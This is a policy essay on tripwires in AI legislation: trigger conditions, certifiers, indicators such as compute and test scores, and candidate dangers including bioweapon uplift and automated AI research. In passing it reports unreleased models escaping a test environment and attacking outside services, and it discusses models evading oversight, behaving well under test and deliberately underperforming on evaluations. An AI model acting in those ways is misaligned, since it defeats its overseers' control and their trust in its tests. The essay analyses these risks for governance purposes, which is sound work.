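# Tripwires for AI legislation: choosing trigger events, monitoring them and appointing the advisers

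## What an AI tripwire is and why lawmakers might agree on one in advance

In AI policy, a tripwire is a condition that people agree on in advance and that requires a stated response once someone with authority finds it has been met. Tripwires suit dangers that do not exist yet but could appear quickly. AI companies have written them into their safety policies since 2023, and a legislature could write them into law.

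One proposed tripwire is AI that can do the work of AI researchers. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) gives two ways of crossing it. The first is for AI to be able to do all the tasks of the main research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, at a similar total cost. The second is for AI, by whatever mechanism, to make AI systems improve dramatically faster than they did in 2022–2024.

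That wording is the *trigger condition*, the exact statement of what someone must observe. It is tied to a *danger*, in this case a feedback loop. Karnofsky estimated that the top research teams had a few hundred people each. An AI model that could do their work might be equivalent to hundreds of thousands of extra researchers, since a company can run many copies. Other dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons, could then arrive before anyone had prepared for them, and a lead of a few months could leave one company or country with vastly more capable systems than its rivals. The *response* is what must happen once the trigger condition is met. Karnofsky suggested security good enough to stop well-resourced spies from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a plan for detecting and preventing AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes, and a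 framework for government oversight and international coordination.

A law needs two more parts, which Karnofsky's paper doesn't cover because it deals only with where tripwires should lie. One is a *certifier*, the person or body with authority to declare that a tripwire has been crossed. In the United States, an obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, a House bill of August 2026 would direct CAISI to monitor how AI systems research and develop later models. Monitoring is a smaller job than certifying, but the same body could do both. The other part is a *date of review*, by which lawmakers must look at the wording again, because it becomes outdated. For example, a comparison with the pace of 2022–2024 made sense in December 2024 but will mean less each year.

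### Tests and promises

Developers and governments use capability evaluations to learn whether a model is near a trigger condition. These are tests of what a model can do, here usually something dangerous. Karnofsky's earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, from September 2024, considers AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs time, money, equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers can instead set participants harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel, to learn which steps novices need help with. The cheapest tests are written questions in biology and chemistry, which were the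 most common kind when Karnofsky wrote.

Quick tests give better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one. If a model cannot answer the test questions, even when skilled testers try to get its best performance, it is unlikely to coach anyone through making a weapon. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that its models now pass most of the quick biological tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not show that it is high. Karnofsky proposes using limit evaluations, the hardest practicable tests of a capability, which come as close to the real danger as safety allows. To assess models' ability to do AI research, evaluators can give them tasks from the daily work of AI engineers, or watch whether new models' performance starts to climb faster than before.

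An if-then commitment is a promise to act on a test result: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, and regulators can enforce them. Karnofsky uses "tripwire" to mean only capability X. In legislation, the word also has to cover the duty to act, because a condition alone doesn't require anyone to do anything.

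AI safety researchers also use the word in an older sense. *Tripwire*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (roughly, aims that its makers did not intend) in an advanced AI and shuts it down automatically. That kind of tripwire is attached to one running system, whereas a legislative tripwire concerns what AI systems in general can do. When a legislative tripwire is triggered, an agency has to make a finding, a company has to add safeguards, or a parliament has to vote.

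### Where the idea came from

Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of their own by mid-2024. Around the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless they reduced them. In the extreme case, according to the text that the Carnegie Endowment primer reproduces, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. Karnofsky's two papers of 2024 then turned company practice into a general scheme, with criteria for choosing tripwires and six candidates. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.)

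A similar proposal came out of the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) called for a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. They argued that people who could not agree on how much AI raises the likelihood of large cyberattacks could still make progress on the appropriate course of action. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, soon noted that the blueprint closely resembled if-then commitments. But the blueprint's responses were public policy, whereas the existing commitments were promises by companies.

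Companies can revise their promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's earlier policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. The company restructured that policy in February 2026.

### The case for deciding in advance

People who disagree about when a danger will come can still agree on what to do if it comes. Forecasts of automated AI research differ widely. In a 2026 report, the think tank IFP cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation by 2028. It also notes that Anthropic's measurements suggest capabilities have started improving faster, while those of the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Karnofsky argues that a tripwire can appeal to both camps, because people who expect the capability soon also expect important safeguards soon, while those who think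 it will come late or never expect few requirements beyond the tests.

Some simple arithmetic shows what this takes. Let *p* be the probability that the condition will come to hold, *L* the harm that the response would avert, *C* the cost of the response and *m* the cost of monitoring. Leaving false alarms aside, the tripwire is worth having if

*p* × (*L* − *C*) > *m*

An alarmed legislator might put *p* at 0.9 and a sceptical one at 0.05. Both can vote yes if they both think *L* is larger than *C*, though the sceptic needs the gap to be more than twenty times the cost of monitoring. Agreement therefore depends heavily on monitoring being cheap.

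The premise fails for a legislator who thinks that automated research would be mostly a blessing. That legislator will put *L* below *C* in the formula and vote no, whatever the expected date. IFP attributes only some of the disagreement to different predictions about how far automation can go, and says that concrete thresholds *might* let the camps compromise. There is little evidence that thresholds produce agreement in practice. Anthropic had hoped that its own thresholds would build consensus among companies and governments, but reported that this mostly did not happen, partly because the company often could not tell whether a model had passed one.

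The next premise, and the best supported, is that legislation is slow. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. AI moves faster. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces; by February 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) says the difficulty for policymakers is that many potential risks "have not emerged yet, but could emerge quickly". Transformer warned that if lawmakers wait until a tripwire is crossed and then need another 24 months, they may be too late. Legislatures can hurry under pressure, but IFP fears that haste would produce bad rules, and gives a recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. A trigger law lets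 lawmakers do the slow work of legislating early, because they pass it now but it takes effect only if a stated event occurs.

The weakest premise is the last one, that agreement is easier before anyone knows whom the rule will affect. A company that might be first or last to cross the line has reason to want a rule it could accept in either position, but everyone can already name the likely companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have covered about five companies. Their account of SB 1047 even suggests that knowing whom a rule will affect can make agreement easier. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its drafters probably added that figure to assure startups that it would cover only very large businesses.

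The premise still holds in a weaker form. Nobody knows which of the five or so companies will cross the tripwire first, and until one does, no customers depend on the product that the response would restrict. The likely targets may also support preparation. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives according to Rep. Whitesides's office, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They did not commit to a particular threshold, which is harder to agree on.

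### Objections

Many critics of early AI rules ask for evidence first. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". A tripwire seems well suited to this demand, since the costly rules take effect only once the evidence arrives.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later argued similarly. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, eventually called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". *Pitfalls* adds that AI companies control much of the evidence, and that the Bommasani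 paper did not disclose industry affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors. It also calls that paper's milestones, including the blueprint, "unworkably vague". A tripwire could likewise delay regulation if its condition is very high or loosely worded, because a legislature could say that it has acted while it waits for proof that nobody is collecting.

The paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to pass process rules at once, because those rules produce evidence. The paper lists fifteen, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In a tripwire law, the duties to test and report should therefore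 apply from the first day, and only the expensive response should wait for the trigger. Otherwise the certifier sees only what companies choose to show. California and New York have since passed transparency laws for developers of the most advanced models that include some of these measures.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harm. On that view, a test result is enough to set off a tripwire, which is necessary if lawmakers want to act before a catastrophe.

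Another objection is that some dangers already justify rules, so a tripwire for them would only be an excuse to wait. This is right, and Karnofsky largely grants it. If safeguards are quick and cheap, developers should adopt them as soon as a risk looks even somewhat plausible. Risks that build up through many small incidents should be dealt with as the incidents appear. Scams and sexual images made without consent need ordinary law now. The harder cases are dangers that have partly arrived. IFP reports that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. And if the forecasts of full automation by 2028 are right, a bill that took 24 months from December 2026 would pass at about the time the tripwire was crossed. For automated AI research, it seems wise to put part of the response,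 such as security for model weights, into force immediately. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include researchers at American and Chinese institutions, already proposes a minimum set of measures.

Winter and Bullock object for a different reason. They argue that governments predict technology badly and should spend almost without limit on general capacity: information from companies, expert staff, model evaluations, security and protection for whistleblowers. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. SB 1047 would have aged no better. Within months of its passage through the legislature, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million,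 far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency write and update such definitions.

This is a good argument for setting a review date and against fixing numbers in a statute, but a weaker one against tripwires in general. Winter and Bullock themselves list if-then rules among the flexible tools that regulators could use. An agency that is able to respond to a danger is not obliged to do so. Even after years of preparation, it may still need new legal powers, and Congress, which would have to grant them, passes few laws. Winter and Bullock also decline to recommend broader emergency powers, because they fear governments would abuse them. A narrow power tied to a stated condition could fill that gap with less risk of abuse.

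A tripwire also depends on its certifier, which cannot certify anything without staff or access to models. The bill that creates the tripwire should therefore fund the certifier too. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year.

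## Choosing which dangers get a tripwire

Each tripwire needs tests, staff and someone to certify it, so a legislature can run only a few. Karnofsky proposes choosing them by five criteria, which together identify dangers that would justify an expensive response if they arrived, but not before.

### Five criteria

A capability qualifies for a tripwire only if there is a plausible account of how it would do harm. It must pose a risk beyond those society already faces if developers release the model widely without special safeguards, so superhuman chess would not qualify.

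The safeguards must also be difficult enough to require long preparation and perhaps new research. Karnofsky's examples include strong security for model weights, a plan against power-seeking AI, and getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably.

To warrant a tripwire, a danger's potential damage must be very high. Karnofsky looks for a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one that costs more than $10 billion. He gives no probabilities, so a legislature would have to choose them and say over what period they apply. If "non-trivial" meant 2% and "substantial" meant 20%, for example, both tests would imply an expected loss of at least $2 billion. The tests rest on the principle that safeguards should prevent more damage than they cost, including losses from any delay to useful applications of AI.

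The damage criterion covers only the damage that remains after people have had a chance to defend themselves. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud. An AI model might be very good at running scams, but the first incidents would lead banks to spend more on detecting fraud, partly with the same kind of AI. The opportunity for fraud could shrink before the losses became enormous. Fraud therefore fails the criterion, although it does harm.

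The description of the capability must be precise enough to design a test from, ideally a limit evaluation. OpenAI's framework at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which testers could interpret in many ways. A fear such as "AI will erode trust in society" doesn't qualify until someone can say what to measure.

The final criterion is that the capability might emerge fairly soon. Karnofsky mostly considers things that some humans can already do and that could be done remotely over the internet, which excludes in-person spying. He also drops a capability if another tripwire would give early warning of it. For legislation, the criterion must also require that the capability does not exist yet. Lawmakers now have more reason to worry about this than Karnofsky had in December 2024.

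### The six candidates, two years later

Karnofsky applied the criteria to four areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and AI that acts autonomously. He talked to company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and subject experts, and roughly estimated the damage. He calls the result a sketch, and no in-depth public analysis existed for any of the six candidates. Karnofsky has family and financial ties to AI companies, so a legislature should ask people without such ties to redo the work. It should also consider that much of the newer evidence comes from Anthropic.

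His first candidate is AI that advises a non-expert on making a basic chemical or biological weapon. The imagined user has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money. The model would have to be as useful as a human expert and give the user a substantial chance of producing and releasing something catastrophic.

The best evidence on this comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.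 Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The models in the study had not crossed Karnofsky's tripwire, but they did seem to help a little with intermediate steps. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

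Results differ for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and often beat experts. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. That is a lower standard than Karnofsky's, which requires a substantial chance of success. We don't yet know whether the models of late 2026 meet his standard, and the obvious way to find out would be to repeat the laboratory trial with them.

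The advanced version of the tripwire is AI that raises several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level that a well-funded team of top experts could reach in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic caught scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biology.

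The models have probably not crossed this tripwire, but no one can say how close they are. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision and found that the decision rested mostly on sessions in which people tried and failed to get expert-level ideas and strategic judgement out of the model.

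Karnofsky offers two candidate tripwires for cyberattacks. The narrower one is AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities or of ways to exploit them. AI has probably already crossed it in practice. Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model generally because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a public model of the same class, but warned that without safeguards people could use it to cause serious damage. A certifier couldn't rule on whether the tripwire had been crossed until "dramatically" was defined with a number.

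The broader candidate is AI that would bring a middling state's remote hacking operations up to the standard of the top intelligence services. Karnofsky proposes testing for this by giving a model to experts like those who staff such operations and having them attack consenting organisations. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The escape of OpenAI's unreleased models in July 2026 suggests that AI can carry out several stages of an intrusion, but it doesn't show that AI can match a major intelligence agency.

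Both are weakest on damage. Karnofsky cites the NotPetya attack of 2017, which cost an estimated $10 billion, and admits that the case for cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some other tripwires, partly because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws. Anthropic seems to agree. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company left cyberattacks out of its main catastrophic threats in August 2026 because they were not catastrophic enough on their own, an omission he finds odd.

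For persuasion, the tripwire is a dramatic rise in the number of people who change their vote, or take some other action, per dollar spent. One advantage is that political scientists already measure this. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people. They found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements among people who saw either. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with traditional methods, which were much easier to use on a large scale. That is at most about a twofold improvement, which is hard to call dramatic, though newer models may do better.

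A tripwire for persuasion would also be of little use until lawmakers decide what it should trigger. Karnofsky suggests that the right response might be tight restrictions, or it might be the opposite, letting everyone use AI for persuasion so that rule-breakers gain no advantage.

The evidence on automated AI research is the most detailed and the most disputed. A small team spent 11 weeks on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), studying internal data on models, computing power and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times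 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

AI has probably not met the first of Karnofsky's two conditions, replacing the main research teams. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For the second condition, the answer depends on whether a doubling of the pace counts as dramatic.

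*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more productive researchers' labour must become to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, a simple economic model makes the pace of discovery proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. This figure is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. On this reading, the tripwire's second condition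 may already hold while its first does not.

### What the list leaves out

Karnofsky's scheme has no tripwire for loss of human control. He treats it mainly as a possible result of automated research or extreme persuasion, and mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight only as possible additions. He also leaves out self-replication, meaning an AI that copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. In 2024 it was reasonable to treat automated research as an early warning for both. Leaving them out is harder to defend after the July 2026 escape. Loss of control is a plausible threat, is difficult to safeguard against and could do enormous damage. Its weakness as a tripwire is that it is hard to test for, because a model that can evade oversight may also behave well when it notices a test.

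The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, focused on control. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

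The statement's red lines on weapons and cyberattacks overlap with Karnofsky's list, which adds persuasion but leaves out power-seeking and deception. The line on self-improvement only partly matches his tripwire for automated research, because a company could double its pace of progress without crossing the line if its staff approved and assisted every step. METR found roughly this at Anthropic.

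A red line also differs from a tripwire in that it marks something that must never happen. Some of the Beijing lines are about what an AI system does rather than what it could do, and a duty to prepare comes too late once a system has seized resources. Lawmakers who adopt a red line therefore still need a tripwire that is triggered earlier. For power-seeking, that might be the ability to defeat a company's internal monitoring in a controlled exercise.

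Social effects such as job losses are also absent from Karnofsky's list. They would emerge over months or years across the whole economy, and no test of a single model could reveal them. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes tying laws directly to these effects. If job losses mount, extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage would start automatically. If employment grows, other laws would take effect, such as better sick leave and fewer subsidies for companies. Taxes and benefits could also move on a sliding scale with employment or inequality.

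A trigger based on observed effects suits harms that build up gradually, such as job losses. Governments already publish employment figures, so monitoring is cheap, and if benefits go to everyone who loses a job, nobody has to settle whether AI caused a particular layoff. The cause matters more if the law also restricts or taxes AI companies, because a recession they didn't cause could then trigger those measures. Effects are a poor trigger for biological weapons, where the first observed effect might be an epidemic. Skladany accepts that catastrophic risks may need bans on certain models, triggered by capability milestones, but leaves policymakers to work out the milestones.

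He also explains that companies' if-then commitments are not enough because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties, and let private firms decide what level of safety is sufficient. Relying on companies to choose the dangers raises the same problem. Most early tripwire proposals came from company policies, and a company has little reason to propose one for unemployment.

### Asking experts what a capability would change

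Applying Karnofsky's damage criterion means estimating how likely a catastrophe is in a world that doesn't exist yet. Conditional forecasting can make this easier. Researchers ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, how likely it would be if AI gained a particular capability, and how likely it would be if certain safeguards were also in place.

Write *E* for the catastrophe, *X* for the capability and *Y* for the safeguards. The yearly benefit of responding is then

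*L* = *D* × [P(*E* given *X*) − P(*E* given *X* and *Y*)]

where *D* is the damage the catastrophe would do. This *L* is the harm averted that a legislator has to weigh against the cost of the response. Capabilities for which it is large deserve a tripwire.

The largest exercise of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised it for thirteen scenarios in which AI reached certain capabilities by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

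The experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if models were also protected against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) and companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA were legally required to screen customers and orders.

In the formula, the drop of 0.85 percentage points for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths means 850 fewer expected deaths a year. If a government values each life saved at $10 million, the safeguards are worth $8.5 billion a year once the capability exists. This figure is rough because it uses the smallest epidemic that the question covered and subtracts one group median from another, and the difference may not match any single expert's view. Lawmakers can still compare it with the cost of screening DNA orders.

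The study also shows how this method can go wrong, because a tripwire based on the experts' expected dates would have been years late. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025. The institute thinks that AI had probably met another of the scenarios by then as well.

Experts also overestimated how well a high test score predicts practical success. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial described above (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, and generalists did best, with 16%, although the groups were small. A legislature that wants such forecasts should not rely on subject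 experts alone.

Forecasters changed their views only modestly after hearing the result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate was 0.7%. They evidently think that a lack of laboratory skill is only one of many obstacles to a novice causing an epidemic.

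Forecasters disagreed about the baseline by much more than any of these changes. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. This suggests that a legislature should pay for a realistic experiment before asking for forecasts.

A conditional forecast also may not measure cause and effect. An expert who hears that AI has matched the virologists may conclude that AI in general is advancing quickly, and raise the risk estimate for that reason. Asking about the safeguards separately helps, because it shows how much risk they would remove.

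### Scoring three candidates

A committee can combine the criteria by scoring each candidate 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion and multiplying the scores. Multiplying is better than adding because a candidate that scores 0 on any criterion should drop out, however well it does on the rest. The scores below are illustrative and are based on the evidence above.

| Criterion | Basic biological weapons | Finding software vulnerabilities | Fully automated AI research |
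|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible threat | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Difficult safeguards | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Very high damage | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Can guide a test | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Possible soon, but not here yet | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Product (out of 32)** | **16** | **0** | **8** |

Vulnerability discovery scores zero because it is probably already here, so lawmakers should regulate it now. Adding the scores would have given it 7 points, against 8 for automated research and 9 for biological weapons, and might well have led lawmakers to set a pointless tripwire. Automated research loses points because its dangers are more speculative and because the most informative research tasks take months to evaluate. In METR's latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

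Biological weapons rank first, but only if today's models cannot yet help a novice do most of the work of making one. If a repeat of the laboratory trial found a much higher success rate, the 1 would become a 0 and the danger would need an urgent law instead of a tripwire. Committee members should also record their scores separately to reveal any disagreement about damage, which a tripwire cannot resolve.

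### Would resilience be better?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make society better able to absorb harm from AI, whatever form it takes. Restrictions meant to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, they say, are hard to enforce and make society more fragile. A model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, so spam filters and browser warnings are better defences. On this view, a model's capabilities are the wrong basis for a threshold, because the danger depends on how people use the model and how well everyone else has prepared.

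Some of the evidence supports them. The laboratory trial found a wide gap between the knowledge models contain and what novices can do with them. Restrictions on models are also imprecise. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. That presumably shut out many biologists with harmless questions.

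But lawmakers can sometimes use both resilience measures and tripwires. The experts in the 2025 study expected a large fall in risk from a package that included both safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders. Karnofsky also writes that "No AI risk is only about AI", and gives controls on DNA synthesis as an example. The criterion of difficult safeguards implies that lawmakers should adopt cheap resilience measures now. Expensive ones, such as stockpiling protective equipment for a whole population, can be part of the response that a tripwire sets off.

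Resilience is most convincing for dangers that give warning, such as fraud, where banks can learn from early losses. It is less convincing for an engineered epidemic, which may be catastrophic the first time it happens, or for automated research, which could produce new dangers faster than institutions adapt. Tripwires make most sense for these last two dangers. Stronger defences can change which dangers need a tripwire. If screening of DNA orders became universal and worked well, we would expect less damage from a novice with an AI adviser, and lawmakers could raise the tripwire for that danger or drop it at the next review.

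## Turning a danger into a condition that can be observed

Once a legislature has chosen a danger, it has to describe what someone would observe if that danger had arrived. This is difficult because the dangers on Karnofsky's list are abilities, which people can only infer from evidence such as test answers, laboratory results, computing bills and accidents. A trigger condition therefore relies on *indicators*, which are measurable quantities or events that serve as evidence of a danger. The choice of indicator largely determines how early a tripwire gives warning and how easily a company can avoid it.

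### Why the catastrophe itself is the wrong condition

The most obvious wording names the outcome lawmakers fear. Some campaigners, for example, want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Only extinction itself would prove that a model fell under this ban, so a court would have to decide beforehand whether the model *could* cause it, and the ban provides no way to find out. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* makes the general point that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without a way to tell which products belong to it. If the ban named a smaller catastrophe instead, courts could enforce it after one happened, but that would be too late to prevent the first.

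Arms control avoids this problem by regulating ingredients. Nuclear inspectors watch for "significant quantities" of material: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement between states, focuses on missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but an inspector can check them before a weapon is used. AI has no single ingredient that indicates danger as clearly as plutonium does, so lawmakers have to choose among weaker indicators.

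The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, partly turns the danger into an observable condition. It defines a catastrophe by its outcome, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of property damage. Its emergency powers require only a finding that such a catastrophe is imminent, so officials could act before it happens. But they would still need indicators to judge when one is imminent.

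### Six kinds of indicator

| Indicator | What someone observes | When it warns | Cost | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of calculations used to train a model | Before training starts | Very low | Train more efficiently |
| Test scores | Tasks the model completes | Once a version of the model exists | Low for short tasks, high for long ones | Make the model underperform |
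| Trials with people | How much AI helps people with a harmless version of a dangerous task | Months after the model exists | High | Choose weak participants or give them a weakened model |
| Incidents | Escapes, thefts, attacks and accidents | After something has gone wrong | Low, until someone has to investigate | Avoid looking, or classify incidents narrowly |
| Use in research or the economy | Share of work that AI does, and how fast the work goes | During the change, or after it | Moderate, but requires inside access | Relabel the work |
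| Expert judgement | Forecasts and opinions | At any time | Low to moderate | Withhold evidence, or lobby over who sits on the panel |

Compute gives the earliest warning because a developer plans its training runs in advance. It is also a crude indicator, since the same amount of compute can produce a model that is good at biology or one that is not. Regulators can adjust for this a little by varying the threshold according to the training data. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

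Test scores are closer to the danger. Kinniment and colleagues at METR measure a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon of leading models was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, in a year evaluators will need tasks that take skilled people about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and someone will have to measure how long those people take.

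Tests also become less useful over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), warns that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to be informative. Test questions also leak into training data. The report recommends that organisations outside the AI companies maintain secret sets of questions and continuously write new ones.

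Companies that game a benchmark usually inflate their models' scores. A tripwire reverses the incentive, because a company that wants to avoid triggering the response needs a low score, and failing a test on purpose is much easier than passing one. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this, so the certifier needs access to the model itself and enough skill to get its best performance.

Trials with people come closest to measuring the real danger, but they are slow. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and newer models had replaced the ones it tested by the time the results came out. A legislature that relied on trials alone would have results only for older models.

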